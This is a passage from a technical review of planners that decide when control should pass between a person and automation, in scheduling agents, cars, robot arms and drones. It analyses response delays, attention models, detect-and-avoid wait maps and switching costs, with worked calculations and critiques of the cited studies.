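The user's location affects the delay and therefore the calculated value of each strategy. People took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation and about an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8 on the researchers' scale, asking first and deciding later scored 41.9, and asking and waiting forever scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored 14.6, no better than deciding alone.

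The researchers used the system in their own group as part of the Electric Elves project. Between June and December 2000, it served ten users and monitored nearly 700 meetings. The MDP version never repeated the serious mistakes of its predecessor, which had once postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Its remaining errors were mostly requests sent a few minutes too early.

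This is better evidence than most planners have, because it comes from real people who responded late. But the users included the system's designers, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. Some users also began arriving early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting. A planner's estimates of human behaviour can therefore go out of date as people adapt to it.

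A simple rule can sometimes replace a full MDP. The group also used an MDP to decide when to stop taking offers to give a research talk. Because the costs and response patterns hardly changed from week to week, the researchers tried replacing it with three lines of code that waited for a set time and then decided. In three recorded cases, the two versions stopped with similar amounts of time remaining: 25% and 26%, 14% and 20%, and 29% and 23%. A simple rule might also work for a car with one driver and one kind of handover, if someone has worked out the right rule.

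In Friday's problem, the user's answer settles the decision and ends the episode, whereas a driver who answers a takeover request still has to drive. Friday's state includes the current time but not when the request went out. This omission doesn't matter if the chance of a response is the same every minute. With a lognormal delay, however, the chance depends on how long the person has already had to respond, so the state must also include the time since the request.

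Dividing time into steps also limits when the software can revise a decision. A planner with ten-second steps can't withdraw a request after four seconds. Nathan Schurr and colleagues later extended this line of work to continuous time and to decisions that the software can interrupt.

### Planning for the person's attention

An average response rate can hide large differences between people. Suppose half of drivers are attentive and gain control with probability 0.8 per step, while the other half are distracted and do so with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.5, but a request with three steps left fails about 14% of the time, compared with 8% if every driver responded at the average rate, because about half of the distracted drivers are still not in control at the hazard. A planner that could tell the two groups apart would ask only the attentive drivers to take over, who fail 2.4%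 of the time, and leave the automation in control for the others. The overall failure rate would then be about 6%.

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, include the operator's attention in the state. They use one MDP for the machine under automation, another for the machine under human control, and a third for the operator's attention, which rises or falls partly in response to the automation's requests. The operator can take over only in attentive states, so the automation can ask for attention now to make a handover possible later, much as the exploration robots of Mouaddib and colleagues do.

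In one example, a robot arm must put a small object and a large one into a box. Working alone, it succeeds on 85% of attempts with small objects and 50% with large ones. An operator controlling the arm succeeds on 95% with small objects and 75% with large ones. At each step, a request for the operator's attention works with probability 0.85. If speed is all that matters, the best policy is for the robot to try the small object, which it handles better, while it asks and waits for attention, and for the operator to handle the large object once they are paying attention.

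Paying attention also takes effort, so Fu and Topcu look for policies that are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy does better on success or effort without doing worse on the other. With a weight of 0.8 on success and 0.2 on effort, the robot still asks for help with the large object but stops asking for attention when only the small one remains, and it never asks if only effort counts.

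Their other example is a robot crossing a small grid of pavement, grass, gravel and sand, with obstacles to avoid. The operator steers better than the automation everywhere except on pavement, where they are equal. Attention has three levels, and the operator can take over only at the highest. If attention rises one level at a time, the robot has to start prompting an inattentive operator at least two steps before it reaches the sand.

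Both are calculated examples with no human participants. Fu and Topcu list as limits their assumptions that the three models are already known and that tiredness and boredom don't affect the operator's skill.

How they model the wait is just as important for safety. They assume that the automation keeps working at its normal level of skill until the operator takes over. In the car example, this would replace the 50% failure rate during the transfer with the automation's own 10%. The failure rate after asking would then be 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.5ⁿ, which is below 10% at every distance. In a model like this, delay can make asking less useful, but not more dangerous than keeping control. The assumption is reasonable for an arm that keeps working until someone takes the controls, but not for a car whose automation switches off first.

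### A transfer inside a route planner

A car can't observe attention directly, but it can infer something about it from whether the driver responds. In the earlier mixed group, half the drivers are attentive and half are distracted. If a driver from this group doesn't respond for one step, the probability that they are distracted rises from 50% to 80%, and after two steps it reaches 94%. A planner can handle this with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which part of the state, such as attention, must be inferred from observations. The planner acts on probabilities about the driver and updates them after each observation.

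Wray and colleagues use a POMDP to plan the seconds of a transfer and a separate planner for the whole journey. Their car can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones, so a person has to drive on the others. Planning an hour's route second by second while accounting for every possible driver response would take a huge calculation, so they solve the transfer problem separately for various situations and give the results to the route planner.

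The transfer model's state contains the time remaining, information about the last message, and the driver's condition, which noisy sensors monitor. The car can send increasingly persistent messages or abandon the transfer. The model also accounts for the annoyance that repeated messages cause. It outputs the probability that each attempt to change controllers succeeds.

The route planner's state combines the car's place on the map with who is driving. Each action combines a direction at a junction with who should drive next. If the automation starts a transfer, it keeps driving until the transfer succeeds. The route planner takes the probability of success from the smaller model. With the invented numbers above, a transfer has an 87.5% chance of succeeding if it starts three steps before the car's permitted road ends, and 98.4% if it starts six steps before. Given these probabilities, the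 planner might choose a slightly longer route that gives the driver more time.

Wray and colleagues' system is "strong" in Zilberstein's sense only if transfers behave properly. To prove that they do, the paper assumes that the car can always abandon a transfer safely, for instance by pulling over. If so, a driver who is slow to respond delays the car but doesn't cause a crash. The assumption may hold on a quiet road but not in the middle lane of a motorway, where the delay is most dangerous.

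Wray and colleagues tested the combined planner on road maps from ten cities and report that collaboration between driver and automation was beneficial. Tests on maps can show whether the planner finds good routes, but not whether drivers respond as the transfer model predicts.

### Operators who vary without a delay

Other planners model the operator in much more detail but do not model the transfer. In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues point out that the planner of Wray and colleagues treats people as perfect drivers once they have taken over. Their own planner accounts for the fact that a person may be unskilled or tired, which cannot be observed directly. At each step it chooses who controls the machine, and the choice takes effect at once.

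In one simulation, a drone has to take a good photo at each of four locations. An alert operator gets a good photo 90% of the time, the automation 60% and a tired operator 30%. The planner judges fatigue from the photos. If the operator is equally likely to be alert or tired, one bad photo lowers the chance that they are alert to 12.5%, and a good one raises it to 75%. The operator is the better choice only when that chance is above 50%, so starting from even odds, a single bad photo is enough to favour the automation. This can be unfair to an alert operator who gets a bad photo by chance, especially because operators in this simulation never recover from tiredness.

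Across 2,000 simulated runs, the planner used at most a few per cent less fuel on average than two planners that didn't learn from the photos. After a bad photo, the drone uses some fuel to try again. No hazard gets closer while the operator picks up the controls, so the test can't show whether this method would be safe in a fast vehicle.

Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, designed their model for a small team of remote operators serving a fleet of delivery vehicles. The model's state can include whether each operator is tired or busy, how good the connection is and how many other vehicles need help. Unlike Costen and colleagues, they assume the planner can observe all this, which is more plausible for busyness than for tiredness.

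They illustrate the benefit with a robot that can reach a valuable destination only by crossing ice. An expert operator can get it across safely, but an apprentice probably can't, and each is on duty half the time. A planner that doesn't distinguish between them estimates a 50% chance of crossing and always chooses the poorer destination. Their planner sends the robot across when the expert is available, and has it drive itself most of the way so that the expert has less to do.

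This model could represent some of the queueing delay described earlier, because a request made while all the operators are busy has to wait. But an operator's override takes effect in the same step, so the model has no period in which the operator is connected but hasn't yet understood the scene.

Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, propose planning over an "interaction context", which covers who has the initiative, how the other party is likely to respond, and whether the task is proceeding normally or recovering from a problem. They object that earlier models may include the probability that help is available but don't let the planner's own choices affect how responsive the person is. In their framework, a planner whose operator is losing interest could delay an action, ask for confirmation or carry on alone, considering how each choice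 affects later cooperation.

That would be a useful addition if needless requests do make people slower. Suppose one needless request lowers the driver's chance of gaining control from 0.5 per step to 0.4. The failure rate after asking three steps before the next hazard would be 12% instead of 8%, so asking would no longer be worthwhile. Shekhar and colleagues argue for the idea in this short paper but don't show how well it works, leaving their proofs and experiments to a longer one.

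| Planner | What can change about the person | Delay before the person acts | Test or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scerri and colleagues | Location and response time | Yes, drawn from a distribution | Seven months of use in a research group |
| Fu and Topcu | Attention | Yes, until attention is high enough | Calculated robot-arm and grid examples |
| Wray and colleagues | Attention, inferred from sensors | Yes, in the separate transfer model | Road maps of ten cities |
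| Costen and colleagues | Skill or fatigue, inferred from results | No | Simulated drone and a computer game |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Skill, fatigue and availability | Only if the operator is busy | Comparisons with earlier planners |
| Shekhar and colleagues | Responsiveness and initiative | Possible, but not specified | Left to a longer paper |

Even a planner with a realistic delay can recommend dangerous handovers if it leaves out the harm that the delay can cause. Scerri and colleagues include that harm as a penalty for waiting, and the example at the start of this section includes it in the failure rate during the transfer. A planner for fast vehicles would need to model the delay and its harm, along with the operator's variable skill, which Costen and colleagues model. None of the six planners combines all three in a test with a moving vehicle and a real driver.

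### Where the probabilities come from

Most of these planners rely on probabilities that the designer supplies. Scerri and colleagues estimated average response times for their own group. Fu and Topcu take the probabilities as given, though they suggest learning them through experiments. Costen and colleagues based their photo success rates on an example in an earlier paper, and say they would collect performance data for a real drone. A car designer could begin with measured takeover times, but these mostly describe groups of people who were expecting a request.

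Mahmud and colleagues let the planner improve parts of its model from experience, which should work better for a fleet that makes thousands of requests than for a driver who gets one every few months. Even with plenty of data, the planner's own decisions can bias what it learns. Suppose a car withdraws every request after three steps. Its records contain no responses slower than that, so the average recorded delay is about 1.6 steps instead of the true two. From this average, the planner would estimate the driver's chance of gaining control at 0.64 per step instead of 0.5. It would then make a request with two steps left, predicting an 8% failure rate when the true rate is 14%. Including the time spent waiting on unanswered requests removes this bias.

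Errors in the probabilities matter most when the choice is close. With three steps left, asking stops being worthwhile if the driver's true chance of gaining control is below about 0.45 per step, only slightly less than the assumed 0.5. With six steps left, asking is still worthwhile if the true chance is as low as 0.26. Similarly, when Scerri and colleagues varied the average response time in Friday's model, the number of states in which Friday asked its user fell sharply around one value and changed little elsewhere.

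Costen and colleagues also tested wrong estimates of how quickly operators tire. The planners assumed that an operator would have a 50% chance of being tired after about seven tasks, while the true figure ranged from two to twelve. The highest average fuel use in this test was more than 10% above any average in the test with correct estimates.

A designer who responds by assuming that drivers are slow can also raise the risk of failure. Suppose drivers have a 0.5 chance per step of gaining control, but the planner assumes 0.3. It won't ask them to take over unless at least six steps remain. With five steps left, the automation therefore keeps control and fails 10% of the time, whereas asking would reduce this to 3.5%. The opposite error is somewhat worse in its worst case. If the planner assumes 0.5 and the true chance is 0.3, it asks with three steps left, which raises the failure rate from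 10% to 18%.

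## How long can a drone safely wait for its pilot?

When a drone meets another aircraft, either its remote pilot or an onboard detect-and-avoid system may be able to steer it clear. The detect-and-avoid system finds other aircraft and proposes or flies manoeuvres around them. It can act at once, while the pilot's commands can arrive seconds late. The pilot has control first, so the danger is waiting too long before the automation takes over. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, calculated how long a drone can hold its course and wait when the round-trip delay to the pilot is between 0.2 and 10 seconds.

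If the onboard system acted whenever a command was missing, it would often overrule a pilot whose answer was already on its way. NASA notes that alerting pilots sooner and at greater distances may help them keep clear of other aircraft, but can also lead to more unnecessary manoeuvres.

### Too close, and nearly colliding

Aviation rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other traffic. *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions* (Guendel, Kuffner and Maki, 2017) gives a numerical version for drones. A drone loses safe separation when three conditions hold at once: the height difference is at most 450 feet (137 metres), the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet (1,219 metres) of each other if neither turned, and their closest approach is roughly 35 seconds away or less. Because of the time condition, a drone flying at 55 m/s towards an intruder flying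 at 100 m/s can lose separation while the two aircraft are still more than five kilometres apart.

A near mid-air collision is much closer. Tabassum and Bai count one when the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 120 feet vertically.

### Building the wait map

Tabassum and Bai model the encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP) with one-second steps. The state contains the intruder's three-dimensional position relative to the drone, its horizontal speed, its heading and the relative vertical speed. The drone flies straight ahead at 55 m/s and chooses each second whether to wait or avoid the intruder. The intruder moves randomly according to preset probabilities. For example, it has five equally likely turn rates, which are 5 and 2.5 degrees per second in either direction and zero.

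Avoiding ends the problem with a reward of zero. Waiting for a second earns

*r* = 1 − min(1220/*m*, 122/*z*),

where *m* is the predicted miss distance and *z* the height difference after that second, both in metres. The reward is negative only when *m* is below 1,220 and *z* is below 122 at the same time. An intruder that will pass 2,440 metres away earns the drone at least 0.5 for waiting, whatever its height. One that will pass 610 metres away at a height difference of 61 metres costs it 1.

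The value of a state *s* is then

*V*(*s*) = max{0, E[*r* + *γV*(*s*′)]},

where *s*′ is the state a second later, E averages over the intruder's possible moves, and *γ* is a factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The zero is the value of avoiding now. Suppose waiting has an 80% chance of earning 0.5 and a 20% chance of costing 1. The average is +0.2, so the drone waits, even though it has one chance in five of getting too close. The designer's choice of constants determines how much risk a second of waiting is worth.

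The reward doesn't include a term for receiving the pilot's command, so a second of waiting counts the same whether the answer is about to arrive or the link is dead. The model also assumes that avoidance always works, however late it starts. The basic drone in Guendel and colleagues' experiments climbed at 500 feet per minute, so it would need 14 seconds to gain 120 feet and 54 seconds to gain 450. A turn may work sooner, but it also takes time.

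Solving the MDP gives only the best action in each state, so Tabassum and Bai calculate the waiting time separately. They trace the possible paths from each state to a loss of separation and average the time those paths take, weighted by probability. The resulting map gives a waiting time for every state, mostly between 5 and 10 seconds, with a full range of 1 to 40. Waiting times are shorter for an intruder approaching head-on than for one catching up from behind, because the gap closes faster.

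An average can hide the dangerous paths, just as it can hide slow drivers. If half of the paths lead to a loss of separation in two seconds and half in ten, the map shows an average of six seconds.

### Who acts when no command has arrived

A separate program checks the map every second. It lets the drone keep waiting, on the course set by the pilot's last command, if the map gives at least four seconds and a look-ahead check predicts no loss of separation within a set period. (The paper doesn't say how long that period is.) If either test fails, the onboard system takes control.

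The program looks up a new waiting time each second, so a drone may wait longer than six seconds after a six-second entry. It could wait for 20 seconds if every new entry were at least four seconds.

Tabassum and Bai chose the four-second threshold with the range of link delays in mind. In their tests with varying delay, the delay averaged about five seconds, with a standard deviation of three. If those delays follow a normal distribution, about 63% are longer than four seconds. Passing the four-second test therefore doesn't mean the command is likely to arrive within the time on the map.

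### What happens to a late command

A command that was safe when the pilot sent it may be unsafe five seconds later. When a command arrives, the program first checks whether the drone can still follow it safely. If so, the drone follows it unchanged.

Otherwise the program keeps as much of the pilot's intention as it can. Suppose the pilot ordered a gentle right turn and the intruder is now too close for it. The program requests a safe manoeuvre to the right from the onboard system, which may have to be sharper than the one ordered. If there isn't one, it accepts a safe turn to the left, because that is still a turn and not a climb or descent. If no turn is safe, it accepts any safe manoeuvre.

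Tabassum and Bai call this blending, but it involves choosing a whole manoeuvre, unlike the weighted mixture of two inputs described earlier. Averaging a command to turn left with a command to turn right could send the drone straight ahead into the intruder.

### Ten thousand simulated encounters

The researchers generated 10,000 four-minute encounters and ran them with five set-ups. In two set-ups, the onboard system took over as soon as a command was missing. The other three allowed waiting.

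| Link delay | Waiting rule | Decisions to wait | Transfers to the onboard system | Pilot commands received | Total time without safe separation* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | None | 0 | 78,842 | 795,163 | 355 s |
| Varying | None | 0 | 87,153 | 793,529 | 378 s |
| 5 s | Constant 5 s | 77,732 | 10,229 | 924,574 | 467 s |
| 4 s | Map | 59,295 | 21,078 | 913,403 | 443 s |
| Varying | Map | 80,650 | 10,278 | 921,993 | 450 s |

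The last column is calculated from the probabilities that Tabassum and Bai report, assuming that they sampled each flight at regular intervals.

When delays varied, the map cut transfers to the onboard system by 88% and increased the number of pilot commands received by 16%. No set-up produced a near mid-air collision.

These numbers are too large to be counts of separate pilot decisions. About 79 commands per four-minute encounter would be one every three seconds, so the simulator was probably counting each moment at which a command was available. A 16% increase in that count doesn't mean pilots made 16% more of the decisions.

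Many of the additional commands also arrived too late to carry out. With the map and varying delays, the drones carried out 853,974 commands unchanged, only 7.6% more than without waiting. The program judged the other 68,019 unsafe and replaced them. On average across the waiting set-ups, 84% of the replacements kept the pilot's direction. The other 16% reversed it, so the drone turned left instead of right, or descended instead of climbing. Tabassum and Bai count these as respecting the pilot's preference because the drone still moved in the same plane, horizontal or vertical, but a pilot watching a delayed display might well mistake one for a malfunction.

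### Did waiting make the drone safer?

With varying delays, fewer encounters involved a loss of separation when the drone used the map than when it never waited, but the reported probability of lost separation rose from 2.36 to 2.81 × 10⁻⁷ "per flight hour". Both can be true because the probability counts moments, not encounters, and the drones that got too close probably stayed too close for longer. In total, drones using the map spent about 450 seconds without safe separation, compared with 378 for drones that never waited, an increase of 19%. All three set-ups that allowed waiting did worse on this measure than the two that didn't.

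The increase is small in absolute terms, at less than a hundredth of a second per encounter. The losses were also minor. Tabassum and Bai scored each one by how far and for how long the aircraft intruded on the other's space, counting a score below 2 as benign and one above 10 as significant. The average was below 1 in every set-up, and the worst single case scored 3.79. They call that case benign too, although it falls between the two categories on their scale.

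Their claim that the risk stays "remote" on the US aviation regulator's scale is harder to accept. They divide the share of time without separation by the 667 hours of simulated flight, but that share is already an average, so the result depends on how much they simulated. Running twice as many similar encounters would halve the reported risk without making any flight safer. A single loss of separation in 667 hours would be 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, which the scale classes as frequent. That label wouldn't be fair either, because the simulated drones met an intruder every four minutes, far more often than real ones do.

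The absence of near mid-air collisions is reassuring, but it isn't evidence of an improvement, because the drones that never waited had none either. Zero events in 10,000 encounters is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. Guendel and colleagues note that safety simulations of this kind typically run millions of encounters to give weaknesses a chance to appear.

The experiment supports the claim that waiting gave the pilot more influence while only slightly reducing separation, but it doesn't show that the influence was useful. The simulated pilot had no advantage over the automation, such as a view of the weather or knowledge of the other aircraft's plans. It chose its manoeuvres with DAIDALUS, a NASA guidance program that the simulator also used for detect-and-avoid. On average, drones strayed 1,689 metres sideways with the map and 1,693 without it, although Tabassum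 and Bai show one encounter in which the drone that waited returned to its route more neatly.

### Was the map necessary?

A constant wait of five seconds did about as well as the map. It led to 10,229 transfers, compared with 10,278 for the map, with slightly more commands received and slightly more time without separation. If most entries on the map are above five seconds, a four-second threshold lets the drone wait in most states. A constant five seconds always passes that threshold, so under the same rule only the look-ahead check could end the wait. The similar results suggest that the look-ahead check, which is much simpler to build than the map, accounted for most of the performance in both cases.

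However, the comparison isn't fair, because the constant wait was tested only with a matching constant link delay of exactly five seconds. None of the five set-ups combined the constant wait with varying delays. The map also led to twice as many transfers with a steady four-second delay as with longer, varying ones, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The map should be most useful against intruders that turn, because a prediction that assumes straight flight can't account for a turn. About 98% of the encounters in which drones lost separation involved a fast, turning intruder. A test made up only of such encounters would measure the map's value better than the overall totals do.

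The map extends only 1,500 metres from the drone in each horizontal direction. Even the slowest head-on intruder it includes, flying at 70 m/s, would cross that distance in 12 seconds. If such an intruder is at a similar height and on course for a near miss, the drone loses separation, by the 35-second definition, before the intruder reaches the edge of the map, so the map cannot help prevent the loss.

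The map is also coarse. Each cell is 250 metres long and wide and 100 metres high, so the map gives the same waiting time for an intruder 10 metres above the drone as for one 90 metres above. The test intruders climbed or descended at up to 10 m/s, but the map only covers rates up to 5 m/s.

The preset probabilities make the intruder move unrealistically. When only its horizontal motion varies, it has just a 4% chance each second of keeping both its speed and its heading, and a 20% chance of gaining or losing 10 m/s, which is about the acceleration of a falling stone. Better data exist in the models of aircraft encounters developed by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. *em overview* describes how most of these models derive their probabilities from radar and other tracking data. It's hard to guess whether realistic intruders would lengthen or shorten the waiting times,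 since they would be more predictable but also less likely to turn away by chance.

### Pilots take longer than the link

The simulated pilot in these tests came from Guendel and colleagues, who based it mainly on experiments with drone pilots at realistic workstations. In their model, the pilot takes an average of 5 seconds to notice an alert and form a plan, 11 seconds to get approval from air traffic control, and 3 seconds to enter and send the manoeuvre, for a total of 19 seconds. In an urgent case the pilot skips the approval, which reduces the total to 8 seconds.

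Both figures exceed the four-second threshold. Under the model's distributions, about 73% of urgent responses take longer than four seconds and 28% take longer than ten, not counting any additional link delay. Waiting a few seconds therefore helps mainly when the pilot started responding well before the drone needed the answer, and does little when the pilot has only just seen the alert.

Real pilots may be slower than the model. The 5-second figure is an approximate average over two experiments. In the later one, pilots took 3.9 seconds, but Guendel and colleagues kept the longer time because the participants knew traffic was coming. Pilots also took longer when the intruder was climbing or descending, probably because a map-like display shows a change of heading more clearly than a change of height. In the first experiment, they took 8.6 seconds to begin contacting air traffic control in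 these cases, compared with 4.4 seconds when the intruder was flying level.

The model reproduces the overall results of those experiments fairly well. Pilots in the second experiment lost separation 38 times, and the model predicted about 34. But Guendel and colleagues checked the model against the same encounters they had used to build it. The model also handles only one intruder at a time and leaves out the decision to return to course, which can bring the drone back into conflict.

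Later measurements give similar times. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) cites tests of ACAS Xu, a newer detect-and-avoid system. Pilots took 17 seconds on average to follow its early guidance, including the time to consult air traffic control. They responded to its last-moment collision warnings in 2.8 seconds on average, though some took more than ten. The paper also cites standards that allow a link delay of one second in each direction and half a second for the display, so a ten-second round trip would mean a badly degraded link.

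### When faster isn't better

Stroeve and colleagues also simulated the effects of those delays. They set 72 pairs of drones on collision courses, with ACAS Xu on both aircraft and simulated pilots who followed its early horizontal and vertical guidance. When they added ten seconds for air traffic control to the usual 4.5-second delay, the share of encounters with a loss of separation rose from 2.8% to 9.7%. With realistic sensor errors, the share was lower but still increased several times over, from 0.8% to 4.2%.

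In the runs without sensor errors, the longer delay also led to near mid-air collisions, but none occurred when the pilots followed the last-moment warnings as well. A slow first response is much less dangerous when there is a fast one as backup, which is also why Tabassum and Bai's drones could safely wait.

However, quick responses can also cause trouble. In one encounter, two drones with the longer delay got past each other. With the shorter delay, each turned away, turned back towards its route as soon as the guidance allowed, and met the other again. They repeated this until the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have passed. Engineers call this livelock: both sides keep reacting but neither makes progress. Stroeve and colleagues warn that an automatic system that strictly followed the early guidance could behave in the same way. Sensor errors broke the pattern in seven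 of ten runs, and a human pilot or controller would probably notice it and choose a different course.

This is a better argument for waiting than anything in the 10,000 encounters, because here a person could contribute something the automation lacks. It applies early in an encounter, when there is time to think, but doesn't justify delaying a last-moment manoeuvre.

Earlier planning may help more than a longer wait. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compared ACAS Xu with a system that uses both aircraft's intended routes and shows the pilot a complete path around the conflict. In its two examples, the route-based system began its turn 160 to 169 seconds before the collision would have happened, while ACAS Xu began at about 100 seconds. The extra minute would help a pilot who needs 17 seconds far more than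 the few seconds shown on the wait map would.

Eight of the nine professional pilots in that study preferred the route-based system, and the ninth had no preference. But they only watched videos in which a simulated pilot responded within one second, so the study didn't test how either system performs when a command is late. The route-based system also needs the other aircraft to share its plans, which many intruders won't do.

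## Can a switching cost stand in for a delay?

Many planners that treat a transfer as immediate add a penalty, or switching cost, for each one. In *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020), for example, the planner adds up penalties for what happens to the machine, for using each controller and for each switch. The chosen controller acts in the same step. A switching penalty makes the planner less likely to hand over control, as a delay should. But a fixed penalty gives the right answers only when a delay does the same harm wherever it occurs.

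### Two controllers with one objective

Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) developed one of the most detailed recent models of this kind in *Flip Co-op* and extended it in *Flip-Team*. In their game, the person and the automation try to minimise the same total cost. They acknowledge in *Flip-Team* that the game is equivalent to an MDP in which one planner chooses for both.

At each step, the person and the automation each either do nothing or act to change who is in control. If the person has control, it passes to the automation only when both act. If the automation has control, the person can try to override it. The attempt is certain to succeed if the automation asks for a handover in the same step, and otherwise succeeds with some probability. The total cost includes a measure of how well the machine is doing, such as its distance from the centre of its lane, plus a cost each time either player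 acts.

Let *d* be the future cost that the person would save by being in control, *c* the charge for trying to override and *p* the probability that the attempt succeeds. (These letters have new meanings here.) An attempt saves *pd* on average, so it is better than doing nothing if

*pd* ≥ *c*.

With *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, an attempt is worth making only if *d* is at least 2. If *d* is 3, an attempt saves 1.5 on average, which is more than its cost of 1. If *d* is 1.5, it saves only 0.75. The threshold of 2 is also the average total cost for a person who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, since that takes two attempts on average.

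An agreed handover also incurs the automation's charge, *a*, but it can't fail. It is better than an override when (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *a*. If *a* is 3 in the same example, an override is best when *d* is between 2 and 6, and an agreed handover is best when *d* is above 6. An override can be the best choice only if *p* is at least *c*/(*c* + *a*), which is 0.25 here.

The published rule seems to miss a case. It leaves the automation in control whenever *d* is below *c*/*p*, but an agreed handover is worthwhile as soon as *d* exceeds *c* + *a*. With *c* = 0.3, *a* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.3, the rule leaves the automation in control until *d* reaches 1, although at *d* = 0.8 an agreed handover would save the two players 0.8 at a cost of 0.5. The proof compares doing nothing with an override, but not with an agreed handover. The omission matters most when *p* is low.

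### What makes the formula simple

The general model allows any costs, but a planner then has to solve it separately for every position of the machine. Banik and Hovakimyan get a closed-form solution by making "linear-quadratic" assumptions. They assume that the machine's next deviation from its target is a fixed multiple of its current one, that both controllers correct in proportion to the deviation, and that every cost, including the switching costs, is proportional to the deviation squared.

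In one example from *Flip-Team*, the person reduces the deviation by 9% per step and the automation by 6%. Each step costs 1.2 times the squared deviation under the person and 1.0 times under the automation. Over a long task that starts with deviation *x*, the person alone would cost 1.2*x*²/(1 − 0.91²), or about 7.0*x*², and the automation alone about 8.6*x*². To allow for switching, the planner works backwards from the end of the task, keeping one multiple of *x*² for each controller. If the machine has several coordinates, the multiples become small matrices.

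The charges in this example are 0.35*x*² for the person and 0.2*x*² for the automation, so an override can't be the best choice if *p* is below 0.64. It first became the best choice at a *p* of about 0.68, and at a *p* of 0.9 it was best in 32 of the 40 steps.

Because *x*² appears in both the saving and the charges, it cancels out, and the rule switches at the same step whether the machine is a centimetre or a metre off course. With several coordinates, the decision can depend on the direction of the deviation but not on its size. The formula also sets the charge for taking over close to zero when the machine is almost exactly on course, and it can't account for an obstacle at a particular distance.

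### The quadrotor test

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, tested the rule on a simulated four-rotor drone that moved only up and down. It had to reach a lower target altitude within 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The simulated person corrected errors quickly but at a high cost, while the automation corrected them more slowly at a lower cost. The probability *p* was 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last eight. The charges were 0.3 for the person and 0.2 for the automation, again multiplied by the squared deviation.

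| Strategy | Average total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Person only | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Person whenever the deviation exceeds 1.0 | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Banik and Hovakimyan's rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Over 1,000 runs, the rule had a 6% lower cost than the person alone and an 11% lower cost than the automation alone. (The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which doesn't match its results.) Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switches for the third strategy's poor result, but it switched only half as often as their rule. Bad timing may be a better explanation, because that strategy switches to the person when the deviation is large and the switching cost is therefore high.

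The rule had a large advantage in this test, because it was given *p* and all the costs in advance and minimised the same total that the researchers used as the score. The result shows that the calculation can work, but it doesn't show that the model describes people. Another result conflicts with the paper's own threshold, which implies that an override can't be the best choice when *p* is below 0.6. The paper reports that the person should keep trying to override from the start, without a request from the automation, but *p* is only 0.3 in those steps.

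A lane-keeping test in *Flip-Team* suggests that the timing of switches sometimes matters little. The switching rule reduced the worst-case cost by about 19% compared with automation alone, but leaving the person in control throughout reduced it by about 18%.

### How much of a delay can *p* represent?

Banik and Hovakimyan don't present *p* or *c* as a measure of delay, and *Flip Co-op* leaves tests with delays to future work. The comparison from here on is this report's own analysis.

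The probability *p* captures part of a delay. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average wait is 1/*p* steps. The quadrotor's values correspond to average waits of 0.14 to 0.33 seconds. An average wait of three seconds would need a *p* of about 0.033, but the whole test lasted only three seconds.

Using such a low *p* creates another problem, because each attempt incurs *c*. With steps of a tenth of a second, a three-second wait means 30 attempts, so *d* has to reach 30*c* before an override is worthwhile. With one-second steps, the same wait means three attempts and a threshold of 3*c*. A designer who changes the step length therefore has to change *c* as well, or the threshold for the same person will be ten times as high with the shorter steps.

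The model also leaves out the delay in the most important case for a Level 3 car, when the automation asks for a handover. If the person acts in the same step, control passes at once, whatever the value of *p*. If the person doesn't act, the request has no effect but still costs *a*. But a real takeover request is supposed to get the person's attention, and the delay is the time this takes.

The papers also define *p* differently. In *Flip-Team* it is the probability that an attempt succeeds, which can depend on the interface's own delay. In the quadrotor paper it is the person's tendency to intervene. Banik and Hovakimyan say in that paper that *p* doesn't directly represent trust or mental workload, and that they haven't calibrated it on real operators. In *Flip Co-op*, they suggest that *p* would be 1 if the person and the automation wanted exactly the same thing. Full agreement can't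 eliminate a delay, though, since a driver who agrees with the car still needs time to look up from a game.

These differences affect any attempt to measure *p*. The quadrotor paper proposes estimating it by counting how often the person overrides the automation when it hasn't asked for a handover. If a driver needs to intervene in only one step out of 100 and always succeeds immediately, the estimate would be 0.01, and the rule would treat the driver as someone who hardly ever manages to take over.

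### When a fixed cost works, and when it doesn't

In the earlier example of 20 seconds of heavy spray, a fixed switching cost would be an exact substitute for the delay. Each second of transfer adds the same risk, so a three-second delay always adds 0.0165 expected accidents, as long as the spray lasts longer than the transfer. A planner that switched instantly and added 0.0165 expected accidents per switch would make the same choice as one that modelled the delay.

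A fixed switching cost cannot stand in for a delay when there is a deadline, because a three-second delay that is harmless far from an obstacle can be fatal close to it. In the earlier planning example, human control lowers the failure rate by eight percentage points, from 10% to 2%. If the human has an even chance of gaining control in each step, the delay adds 24 percentage points of risk when one step remains, 12 when two remain, 6 when three remain and less than 1 when six remain.

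No single switching cost can stand in for the delay. If the cost is below eight points, the planner hands over at every distance, even one step from the hazard, where the true failure rate is 26%. If it is above eight points, the planner never hands over, even six steps away, where a handover would reduce the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%.

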